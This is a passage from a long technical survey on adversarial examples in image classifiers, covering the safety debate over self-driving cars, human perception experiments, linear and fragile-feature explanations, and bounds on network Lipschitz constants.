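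Errors can be rare and still lie close to every input without being dense. Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that a classifier errs on 100 evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth wide. Only one input in 10,000 is an error, so a test on 1,000 random inputs would have about a 90% chance of finding none. Yet no input is more than 0.005 from an error. In the same way, a network's errors lie close to nearly every input, but at a measurable distance. That distance would be zero if the errors were dense. Because it isn't, training or design might increase it.

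Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, later rejected the idea that errors occupy small pockets. One network his team tested labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses with high confidence. This is compatible with the low error rate on photographs, because noise images make up most possible inputs but a camera almost never produces them. Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not know how often such errors occur in practice.

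### The argument that no network can be relied on

In May 2014, Mike James drew out the implications for safety in an article on the programming website I Programmer. mikejuk (2014) posted a summary, *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, on the discussion site Slashdot, where it attracted 230 comments. The argument became famous through the example of a self-driving car whose network mistakes a pedestrian standing in front of the car for a clear road.

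Online discussion of the paper repeated the "rational numbers" analogy without its hedge. One commenter on Slashdot quoted an earlier wording of the paper in which the analogy was "the explanation" rather than a possible one. In June, KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* said the paper had claimed that the set of errors was dense.

James's argument needs five premises, two of which he left unstated:

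1. Every deep network has misclassified inputs very close to its correctly classified ones. *In 2014 this was true of every network the team had tried. Later evidence must decide whether other training or another design can prevent it, and up to what distance.*
2. Networks therefore "do not seem to be continuous with respect to the decisions they make". *This needs no experiment, since it is true of every classifier that uses more than one label.*
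3. This is a new sort of instability. *It was newly discovered in image networks, but the linear classifiers in the same experiments had it too.*
4. (Unstated.) A network in use will meet inputs in its blind spots often enough to matter. *Later evidence must decide.*
5. (Unstated.) Nothing else in the system can make up for the instability, so it has to be eliminated. *Later evidence must decide.*

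From these James concluded that nobody can rely on a neural network in a safety-critical system until researchers have eliminated the problem.

Discontinuity doesn't show that networks are unreliable, because even a perfect classifier would be discontinuous. A better argument uses the distances that Szegedy and colleagues measured. They found that changing the pixels of an ordinary photograph by an average of two grey levels can change its label, which is alarming whether or not the network is continuous.

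The conclusion is also too broad. Zakrzewski had proven limits on the error of his small fuel-tank network, and the 2013 discovery did not invalidate them. The argument can apply only to networks that have very many inputs and no trusted function to check their outputs against. Those include any network that detects pedestrians.

Commenters on Slashdot questioned the argument's unstated premises. Several pointed out that a car's camera captures a stream of images, so a frame in a blind spot would be followed milliseconds later by a slightly different one, and the car could ignore a label that changed only briefly. One commenter asked how big the blind spots are compared with the regions of correct answers, since small, scattered ones would have little practical effect on a moving camera.

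That reply was reasonable given the evidence then available, because Szegedy and colleagues had altered one stored image at a time. But it depends on errors in successive frames being nearly independent. According to Elsayed and colleagues, Kurakin and others later found that adversarial examples could remain adversarial when photographed, despite changes in lighting and camera effects. Errors that persist through such changes may well persist from one frame to the next.

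Another commenter thought that a system could be useful if it was stable for 99.999999% of inputs. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so one bad frame in 100 million would still mean one about every 926 hours. To meet even the lowest integrity level of IEC 61508, which allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the designer would have to show that fewer than about one bad frame in a hundred leads to danger.

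### The reply of Neocleous and Schizas

Costas Neocleous and Christos Schizas, two researchers in Cyprus, published an early academic reply in 2014, *On the Claim for the Existence of “Adversarial Examples” in Deep Learning*. They called the claim premature and gave three reasons.

They first objected that Szegedy and colleagues had tested only feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once, from input to output. Recurrent networks, which have feedback connections as the brain does, might behave differently. They were right about the evidence, but it gave little reason for hope, because a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps computes the same function as a feed-forward network with repeated layers. Researchers have since found that recurrent connections can improve robustness, but they fall far short of making networks immune.

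They also objected that nobody had proved that all networks have blind spots. No proof could cover every network, since one that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples. But safety depends on whether the particular network in the car has dangerous blind spots, and whoever wants to deploy that network has the burden of showing that it doesn't.

Their third point was an analogy with people. Some individuals correctly identify images that most others mislabel, so some networks may also classify adversarial examples correctly, and it is "rather a matter of finding these networks". Szegedy and colleagues' own data reveal the flaw in this argument. The network trained on the second half of MNIST correctly classified more than 90% of the digits that fooled the networks trained on the first half, but it misclassified every digit altered to fool it, at an average distortion of 0.058.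 It is easy to find a network that resists a given set of adversarial examples, but hard to find one that resists examples made to fool it.

Neocleous and Schizas compared the phenomenon to chaotic systems, where a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different outcome. That difference keeps growing as long as the system runs, up to the system's limits, whereas in a feed-forward network it passes through a fixed number of layers, so one can bound its growth in advance, as the calculation for AlexNet does.

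They also quote a sentence saying that such errors "can never occur with smooth classifiers by their definition". The February 2014 version of the paper no longer contains this sentence. Dropping it was wise, because the linear classifiers failed so easily.

Neocleous and Schizas doubted the claim but took the danger seriously. Their examples include a driverless car that fails to recognise a person, a false cancer diagnosis, and a building that the military bombs by mistake. They wrote that the findings should make engineers very cautious about critical applications, and they feared that the issue might hold back neural networks as Minsky and Papert's criticisms had in the 1960s. Their view of practice was close to James's, but they disagreed with James about whether the fault was permanent.

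### Do people have blind spots too?

The Slashdot summary ended with the question of whether the human brain has similar built-in errors. Elsayed and colleagues argue that the answer affects what engineers should aim for. If the brain resists such changes, that proves resistance is possible, and machines might copy the mechanism. If it doesn't, researchers should perhaps stop trying to build robust classifiers and instead design systems that are secure despite having fragile parts.

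Goodfellow thought it was obvious that human brains don't make the same mistakes as neural networks. Adversarial examples carry over between networks, so if our brains made those mistakes too, the altered pictures would be optical illusions for us, but they look like ordinary pictures.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. They altered images to fool ten networks at once, after adding a filter that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The changes were large for this field, at 32 grey levels in the maximum norm. Each person saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask, and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers applied the same change upside down to some images, which hardly affects a network.

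People made more mistakes with the adversarial images than with the flipped control. In another condition, neither of the two answers was right (an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example), and people chose the answer the image had been altered towards more often than chance would predict. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of 0.66. The images made by Elsayed and colleagues also fooled two networks that had not been used to design them, at rates between 57% and 89%.

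Most of the effect disappeared when Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog task. Error rates were then 13.5% with the adversarial images and 8.9% with the control. They concede that changes this large may simply have covered up useful parts of the picture.

Their main experiments avoid both the time limit and the large changes. People saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. They had to say which looked more like a cat. When no pixel changed by more than 2 grey levels, people picked the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the changes picked that version on 85.3% of trials. The effect on people is small (Cohen's $d$ of about 0.2) but statistically reliable, because each experiment had nearly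 400 people.

The omelette still looked like an omelette to people, and when asked directly what a single altered image showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 grey levels. The experiments show that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but that in people these patterns almost never outweigh the rest of the picture. People's sensitivity to them is therefore not a blind spot in the sense that matters for safety.

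Researchers had already disagreed about how much human and machine vision have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which label a machine would give to an image designed to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak, reflected educated guesses from features such as colour, and fell to near chance under better controls. Many of the images were visibly strange, so this dispute has little bearing on small changes to ordinary photographs.

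Using different networks to design the changes produced a much bigger effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of animals using networks already trained to resist adversarial changes of Euclidean norm up to 3. They showed people each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds, with no visual mask, and asked them to choose from nine possible answers.

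When the changes to an image had a Euclidean norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect when they were designed with an ordinary network or made by blending in a real photograph of the target animal. Unlike in Elsayed's experiment, longer viewing made little difference, at least up to 800 milliseconds.

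The project page of Gaziv and colleagues gives a distance of 3 as the usual upper limit in studies of attacks on networks. For comparison, the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives the size at which random changes begin to affect recognition and the typical distance between natural images.

| Euclidean norm | Effect or comparison |
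|---|---|
| 2.5 | Average change that made AlexNet answer "ostrich" |
| 3 | Usual upper limit in attacks on networks |
| 30 | Designed changes alter about 90% of people's answers; random changes only begin to affect them |
| 132 | Median distance between two natural images |

Small changes to an image can change people's answers too, but the ones researchers have found are about 12 times as large as those that change AlexNet's. Compared with networks trained to resist attack, people needed only about twice as large a change to be disrupted to the same degree.

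It is harder to say whether such images count as human errors, because if nine people in ten see a frog in an altered photograph of a dog, perhaps it is now a picture of a frog. Petersen and Zech's definition requires a human to put both images in the same class, which rules out adversarial examples for humans. Elsayed and colleagues instead define a mistake relative to the label that people gave the original image, and assume that small changes do not alter the true class. They based this assumption on what people see without a time limit, and noted that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels. An earlier version of their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), illustrates the difficulty with an image of a cat that looks like a dog no matter how long people look at it, although the cat's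 whiskers are still there.

The same ambiguity affects networks' scores. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attack methods also fool people who have enough time to look. A benchmark that keeps the original labels for these images marks a network wrong for giving an answer that people would give too. *L-WISE* (2024) describes small changes with the opposite effect, which push an image towards its correct class and make it easier for people to recognise.

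More recent work has moved from studying people's answers to studying the brain itself. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) design image changes that target chosen groups of neurons. Researchers still disagree about how far robust networks share our categories, and a November 2026 paper is titled *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

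All the human distances, including the distance of 30, are only upper limits. Szegedy and colleagues could follow the slope of the network they were attacking because they had its weights. Nobody has the weights of a brain, so researchers have to design their images on a network and hope that they also work on people. People may therefore have much closer blind spots that nobody knows how to find.

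## 2014 to 2019: why small changes in the input add up to a different answer

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues could find an error close to nearly every image, but they could not explain why. They pictured countless tiny pockets of error, which would require a very jagged function, and nobody could explain how training would produce one. Within a year, two members of the team proposed a simpler explanation: even a function with an ordinary slope can produce these errors if the image has enough pixels, because the effects of small changes to each pixel add up.

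### Many small changes that all push the same way

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a linear score, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b.$$

Let $F$ be the score of one class minus the score of another, so that the label flips when $F$ changes sign. If a perturbation $\delta$ changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, then

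$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

An attacker reaches this limit by adding $\varepsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting $\varepsilon$ from every pixel with a negative weight. If the weights have an average absolute value of $m$, the limit is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. The limit grows with $n$, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

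Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, and suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.007, which is less than two grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A perturbation that matches the signs of the weights moves the score by

$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5.$$

If the signs are random instead, most of the terms cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$, here 388, so the score moves by only

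$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times 388 \approx 0.03.$$

The two perturbations have the same maximum norm and the same Euclidean norm, 2.7, which is close to the average size of the changes that made AlexNet classify images as "ostrich". The random perturbation has almost no effect, but the aligned one turns the original class's lead of 5 into a deficit of 5.5. In a two-class softmax, this lowers the probability of the original class from 99.3% to 0.4%.

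The function in this example is not steep. Its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is about 3.9, compared with the crude bound of 800,000 for AlexNet. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint signal that happens to match its weights, but not to much stronger signals that don't.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, since designers favour nearly linear parts such as ReLU to make training easier. To test this, they altered images in a single step:

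$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the training loss for image $x$ with correct label $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives how steeply the loss rises with each pixel. This "fast gradient sign method" uses only the slope at the original image. If a function were very jagged, that slope would be a poor guide to its values further away.

It turned out to be a good guide. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST digits, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. The changes to the images are large, with a Euclidean norm of 7, but people can still read the digits. On a photograph, $\varepsilon = 0.007$ was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image network.

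Goodfellow and colleagues also varied $\varepsilon$ along the same direction for one digit. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of $\varepsilon$. Errors therefore occupied broad regions, at least along this line. This helps to explain why the same altered input can fool different networks, since networks with similar weights will have errors in similar directions. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread a digit altered to fool the deep network, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

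### Random noise and worst-case noise

The gap between 10.5 and 0.03 in the example is a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that roughly the same factor applies to deep networks if their decision boundaries are flat enough.

As with the noisy digits of 2013, very little of a random perturbation points towards the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the nearest point on it is a distance $r$ from the image, a random perturbation has to be roughly $\sqrt{n}\,r$ long to change the label. For ImageNet photographs, $\sqrt{n}$ is nearly 400.

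Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small compared with $1/r$. They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{n/m}$. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as an attacker who controls them all would need, and it may still be invisible in a photograph.

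They tested the formula on four networks with 1,000 images each. For subspaces with 1/100 to 1/4 of the dimensions, the average distance to an error was never more than 10% above the prediction. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) worked out separate predictions for uniform and Gaussian noise and found that they accurately matched the behaviour of deep networks.

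In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the boundaries between classes were nearly flat except where several classes met. A slice can miss a great deal in 150,528 dimensions, but the accurate predictions also suggest that the boundaries are nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues also made a network classify an image as a pineapple by adding an invisible pattern made up only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

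### From errors under noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reversed the argument by asking how close the nearest error must be to the original input if errors under random noise are common enough to measure.

If every pixel gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the part of the noise that points straight at a flat boundary has the same standard deviation. The image crosses the boundary when this part exceeds the distance $r$, so the error rate $p$ is

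$$p = \Phi(-r/s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is −2.33. With $s = 0.1$, the boundary is at a distance of 0.23.

The typical length of the noise, $s\sqrt{n}$, depends on the number of pixels, although the formula does not. For an image with 150,528 values, this length is about 39. A network that correctly labels 99 of 100 noisy copies at a distance of 39 therefore has an error at 0.23, about 170 times closer. A single flat boundary, with no pockets of error, explains both the high accuracy on noisy copies and the nearby error.

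For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. Most of the results lay close to the line the formula predicts. For one panda photograph, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies with noise of $s = 0.08$ "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class, and a search found an image labelled "miniature poodle" at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so a low error rate for one class doesn't rule out a nearer boundary with another.

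On this account, adversarial examples and ordinary errors under noise are one phenomenon, seen at two distances. The formula also shows what it would take to get rid of the nearby errors:

| Distance to a flat boundary | Error rate under noise with $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.31 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 1 | about 8 in 10²⁴ |

A tester who tried a million noisy copies would probably see no errors in either of the last two cases. Networks make errors far more often than that. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on small colour photographs with noise of $s = 0.15$ labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

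The formula is an approximation for clean images because it assumes a flat boundary. For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds whatever shape the errors take. If noise causes an error rate $p$ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. At a given error rate, no shape keeps errors farther from the typical noisy image than a flat boundary does.

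The theorem allows a network to be stable near clean images but unreliable far from them. Ford and colleagues found an MNIST network like this. Adversarial training had made it more stable but no better at handling noise, and its boundary was not close to flat. Stability against small changes also doesn't protect a network against every kind of bad image. Ford and colleagues found that training against either noise or attacks made networks worse at recognising images in fog or with low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained network was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

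Studies disagree somewhat on whether training on noise helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved stability, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that a network trained on noisy digits still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. But Goodfellow's test used changes with a Euclidean norm of 7, over four times the average for the changes that fooled the small networks of 2013. A modest gain in stability could easily go unnoticed with changes that large.

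Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary and adversarial errors on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. The ordinary test errors lay near the true border between the classes, where people also struggle. Adversarial errors lay almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Limiting the search to images that the task might produce eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors. A good score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence about errors on images close to them. This does not refute Ford's relation, because noisy images aren't ordinary test images.

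### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, thought Goodfellow's argument was insufficient. The change in the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself if the weights and pixel values stay similar. The ratio of the change to the score is what matters, and it can stay the same as the number of pixels grows.

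They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. The perturbation that fooled the classifier on 99% of the digits had a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

The objection is sound, but part of the linear account still holds. Adding pixels increases the effect of an aligned perturbation relative to random noise of the same size, but not necessarily relative to the difference between a 3 and a 7, which also grows when the same strokes cover more pixels.

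Linearity can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples, because Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classifier that has none. In their images of 100 × 100 pixels, the left half is always random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. An attacker has to turn the entire right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and people would then be unsure of the class too.

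Their third objection is weaker. They pointed out that linear classifiers on MNIST fail only after visible changes, which look rather like an average 3 minus an average 7, while deep networks on photographs fail after invisible ones. But this comparison varies the kind of image as well as the kind of classifier. In 2013 tests on MNIST, the linear classifier with the weakest penalty and the small deep networks had failed after changes of nearly the same size.

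Tanay and Griffin offer their own explanation, which is that the boundary tilts. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt so far in a direction with little variation that it passes close to the data, yet the classifier can still label nearly all the data correctly. An extreme case is the earlier classifier that used the sign of $0.01x_1 + x_2$ on data where $x_2$ was always zero. In another example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

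They blamed the strongest adversarial examples on overfitting, which a suitable penalty during training should prevent. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training undoes the tilt. Tilting explains how a network can be both accurate and unstable. The overfitting explanation has held up less well, because some of the directions along which the boundary tilts turned out to be useful.

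### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely on faint patterns that really do help to identify the class. A feature, in their terms, is any function $g$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

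$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, g(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A pattern can pass the first test but fail the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over an equally predictive texture that people can't see.

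To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a wrong class, altered the image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean norm so that the network would choose that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the altered images look mislabelled. They then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

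If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing useful from them. The table gives the second network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs, and results for a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, where the limit was 3.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
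| Altered, with a random class as the label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the next class on the list as the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because there the visible content is actively misleading. If every picture labelled "cat" shows a bird, a network that learned from visible shapes would call real birds cats. That the new network still got 43.7% right means that the invisible alterations contained information about real cats. (In the random version, a little information could also have leaked in through visible features. The last row rules this out as the explanation.)

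Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building new training images that kept only the features used by a network that had learned to resist attacks. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was 85.4% accurate on normal photographs and 48.2% accurate under attacks of norm 0.25. A network trained in the same way on the original images was 4.5% accurate under those attacks. At norm 0.5, the two networks were 21.9% and 0% accurate, while a network trained adversarially was 70.9% accurate.

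The features account also explains why inputs altered to fool one network often fool others, since networks that learn from similar data will find the same faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) credits the experiment with finally explaining this transfer.

The fragile-features account combines easily with the linear one. The product $\varepsilon m n$ shows how thousands of tiny changes can outweigh the visible content of a picture, and the features account gives a reason why the network has those weights. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless criticized linearity as an explanation, noting that some adversarial examples violate it and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. They also thought that Ford's relation left open why networks make errors under noise.

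If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a more accurate network is not necessarily more stable, because fragile features improve accuracy. Designers would have to discourage networks from using those features. But Ilyas and colleagues conceded that adversarial examples may have other causes too. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about real images.

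### Features and bugs in 2025 and 2026

The features account is now the usual starting point. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, attributes the vulnerability mainly to fragile features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues call the theory widely accepted. They also repeated the relabelling experiment and got similar results (62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for the next class on the list).

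They also found that it covers only some of the errors. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial example made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, the perturbation had probably altered a feature that all of them used. If the copies' outputs hardly changed, Crawford and colleagues called the example a bug, meaning a flaw specific to one set of weights.

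On CIFAR-10, the mix depended heavily on the size of the attack. When no pixel could change by more than 1/255, about 64% of the successful attacks moved the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. The share fell to about 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Networks trained on examples designed not to transfer scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary photographs, about the same as guessing.

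The bugs fit part of the 2013 account because they lie in sharp dips of the loss, whereas the loss around feature-based errors is about as smooth as it is around ordinary images. A training method that favours flatter solutions removed many of the bugs but did not make the features more robust. An attacker could still manipulate them with perturbations whose average Euclidean norm was only 0.38, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network. Linearity therefore cannot explain all of the smallest perturbations, though the broad slopes that Goodfellow and colleagues described still fit many of the larger ones.

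Crawford and colleagues also weakened the claim that fragility is a property of the dataset. A network trained on images rebuilt from robust features had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at 8/255. Most of the errors at 8/255 came from fragile features that the new network had apparently built from the supposedly robust images. All the evidence comes from small pictures of objects and house numbers, so the proportions may differ for the large photographs and video a car would use.

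The distinction could matter for a self-driving car, because the two types of error respond differently to ordinary changes in the picture. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial images. After these changes, 95% of the images made by a standard attack kept their wrong label, while 86% of those designed not to transfer went back to the right one. The Slashdot commenters who expected a blind spot to vanish in the next video frame may therefore have been right about bugs, but errors caused by fragile features are much more likely to persist.

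## 2017 to 2026: measuring how smooth trained networks are

Broad slopes and sharp dips can both put an error next to a correctly classified image, so it would help to know how steep trained networks are. The Lipschitz constant is the natural measure, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Researchers instead calculate an upper bound from the weights and measure a lower bound on data. For a standard photograph classifier, the two bounds differ by a factor of about $10^{40}$.

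### Why the exact constant is out of reach

The Jacobian of a network at an input is the table of how fast each score changes with each input value. Its norm is the factor by which the network stretches a tiny step in the worst direction, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all inputs. For a ReLU network, the Jacobian at $x$ is

$$J(x) = W_\ell D_\ell(x)\, W_{\ell-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_0.$$

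The $W$s are the weight matrices. Each $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is active at $x$ and a 0 for every unit that ReLU sets to zero.

One could try every pattern of ones and zeros and keep the largest norm. But Pintore and Després (2024) point out in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units. The small MNIST network of 2013, with two hidden layers of 100 units, has $2^{200}$ patterns, or about $10^{60}$. Many of these may not occur for any input, so even a complete search could return a number that is too high.

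Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding a network's steepest slope is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. They started with the problem of choosing numbers between 0 and 1 to maximize a certain sum of squares, which was already known to be NP-hard. They then built a network whose steepest slope gives the answer to that problem. A fast way to find the steepest slope of every network would therefore solve the original problem quickly too, and most computer scientists believe no fast method for it exists.

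The theorem describes the worst case, and exact answers are possible for small networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods, including mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound search, all of which take exponential time.

### The bound from above

Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a bound in a fraction of a second, which is how Szegedy and colleagues arrived at theirs for AlexNet:

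$$L \le \|W_\ell\| \cdot \|W_{\ell-1}\| \cdots \|W_0\|.$$

The trouble is that a layer stretches different directions by different amounts, and the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ each have a norm of 10, so the bound for $A$ followed by $B$ is 100. But $B$ undoes $A$, so applying both leaves distances unchanged. A ReLU network that alternates between them, using each 20 times, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its bound is $10^{40}$.

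The product is also too large for trained networks, though by less. Scaman and Virmaux considered layers that each have one dominant direction, unrelated to the directions of neighbouring layers. Each ReLU layer then makes the product too large by a factor of about $\pi$, so for a network with five weight matrices and four ReLU layers between them, it is nearly 100 times too large. Their method, SeqLip, removes some of this overestimate by treating neighbouring layers in pairs.

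To see how much, they trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, a grid search over the input space gets very close to the true constant.

| Layers | Estimate from the data | Grid search | SeqLip bound | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 21 | 33 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 73 | 134 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

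The steepest slope hardly changes between four and seven layers, but the product grows ninefold. At ten layers, the product is over 1,000 times too high. The estimate from the data is too low by less than a factor of two.

For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux calculated a product of 36 million and lowered it to about 5.5 million with an approximate version of SeqLip. They did not determine whether the true constant is close to either number. Szegedy's figure, for a different set of trained weights, was 800,000.

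Some of the excess comes from using the wrong constants for individual components. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note that the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation, is 1/4, not the 1 given in the literature. In a network with four sigmoid layers, that error alone makes the product 256 times too large.

### The bound from below

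Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, instead computed a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by taking the largest Jacobian norm across the training examples. The true constant can't be smaller than the slope at any of those points. They also tracked the product of layer norms.

Both bounds grow during training. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on the small dataset MNIST1D, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 and the upper bound by a factor of 66. With 65,536 hidden units, the factors were 40 and 10.

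The 63-fold increase does not mean that training makes a network 63 times less stable. An untrained network is nearly flat because it does not yet distinguish the classes, so its margins are tiny too. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss function, also pushes the scores to grow, and scaling them all up makes the network steeper without changing any label. Larger scores don't fully explain the increase, though, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, where the scores have fixed targets.

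Khromov and Singh then moved to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training, and by the end it was some 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. An upper bound this loose is practically uninformative about the network. The lower bound takes a lot of compute because a Jacobian for ImageNet has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Computing one for each of the 1.2 million training images would take almost as much compute as training the network, so they used 200,000 images.

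In a toy experiment, the lower bound was much closer than the upper bound to the steepest slope found by sampling. A network was trained on 45 points in a square, drawn from three overlapping classes, until it classified all of them correctly. The lower bound, computed from those points, was 136, and the upper bound was 389. Sampling a million points across the square gave a maximum slope of 144. The slopes were steepest near the decision boundary, and the training points lay close to it, so the slopes measured there came close to that maximum.

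Three further checks on real datasets came out the same way:

- For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and blended them in pairs. The slopes rose, but the shift was less than a factor of two.
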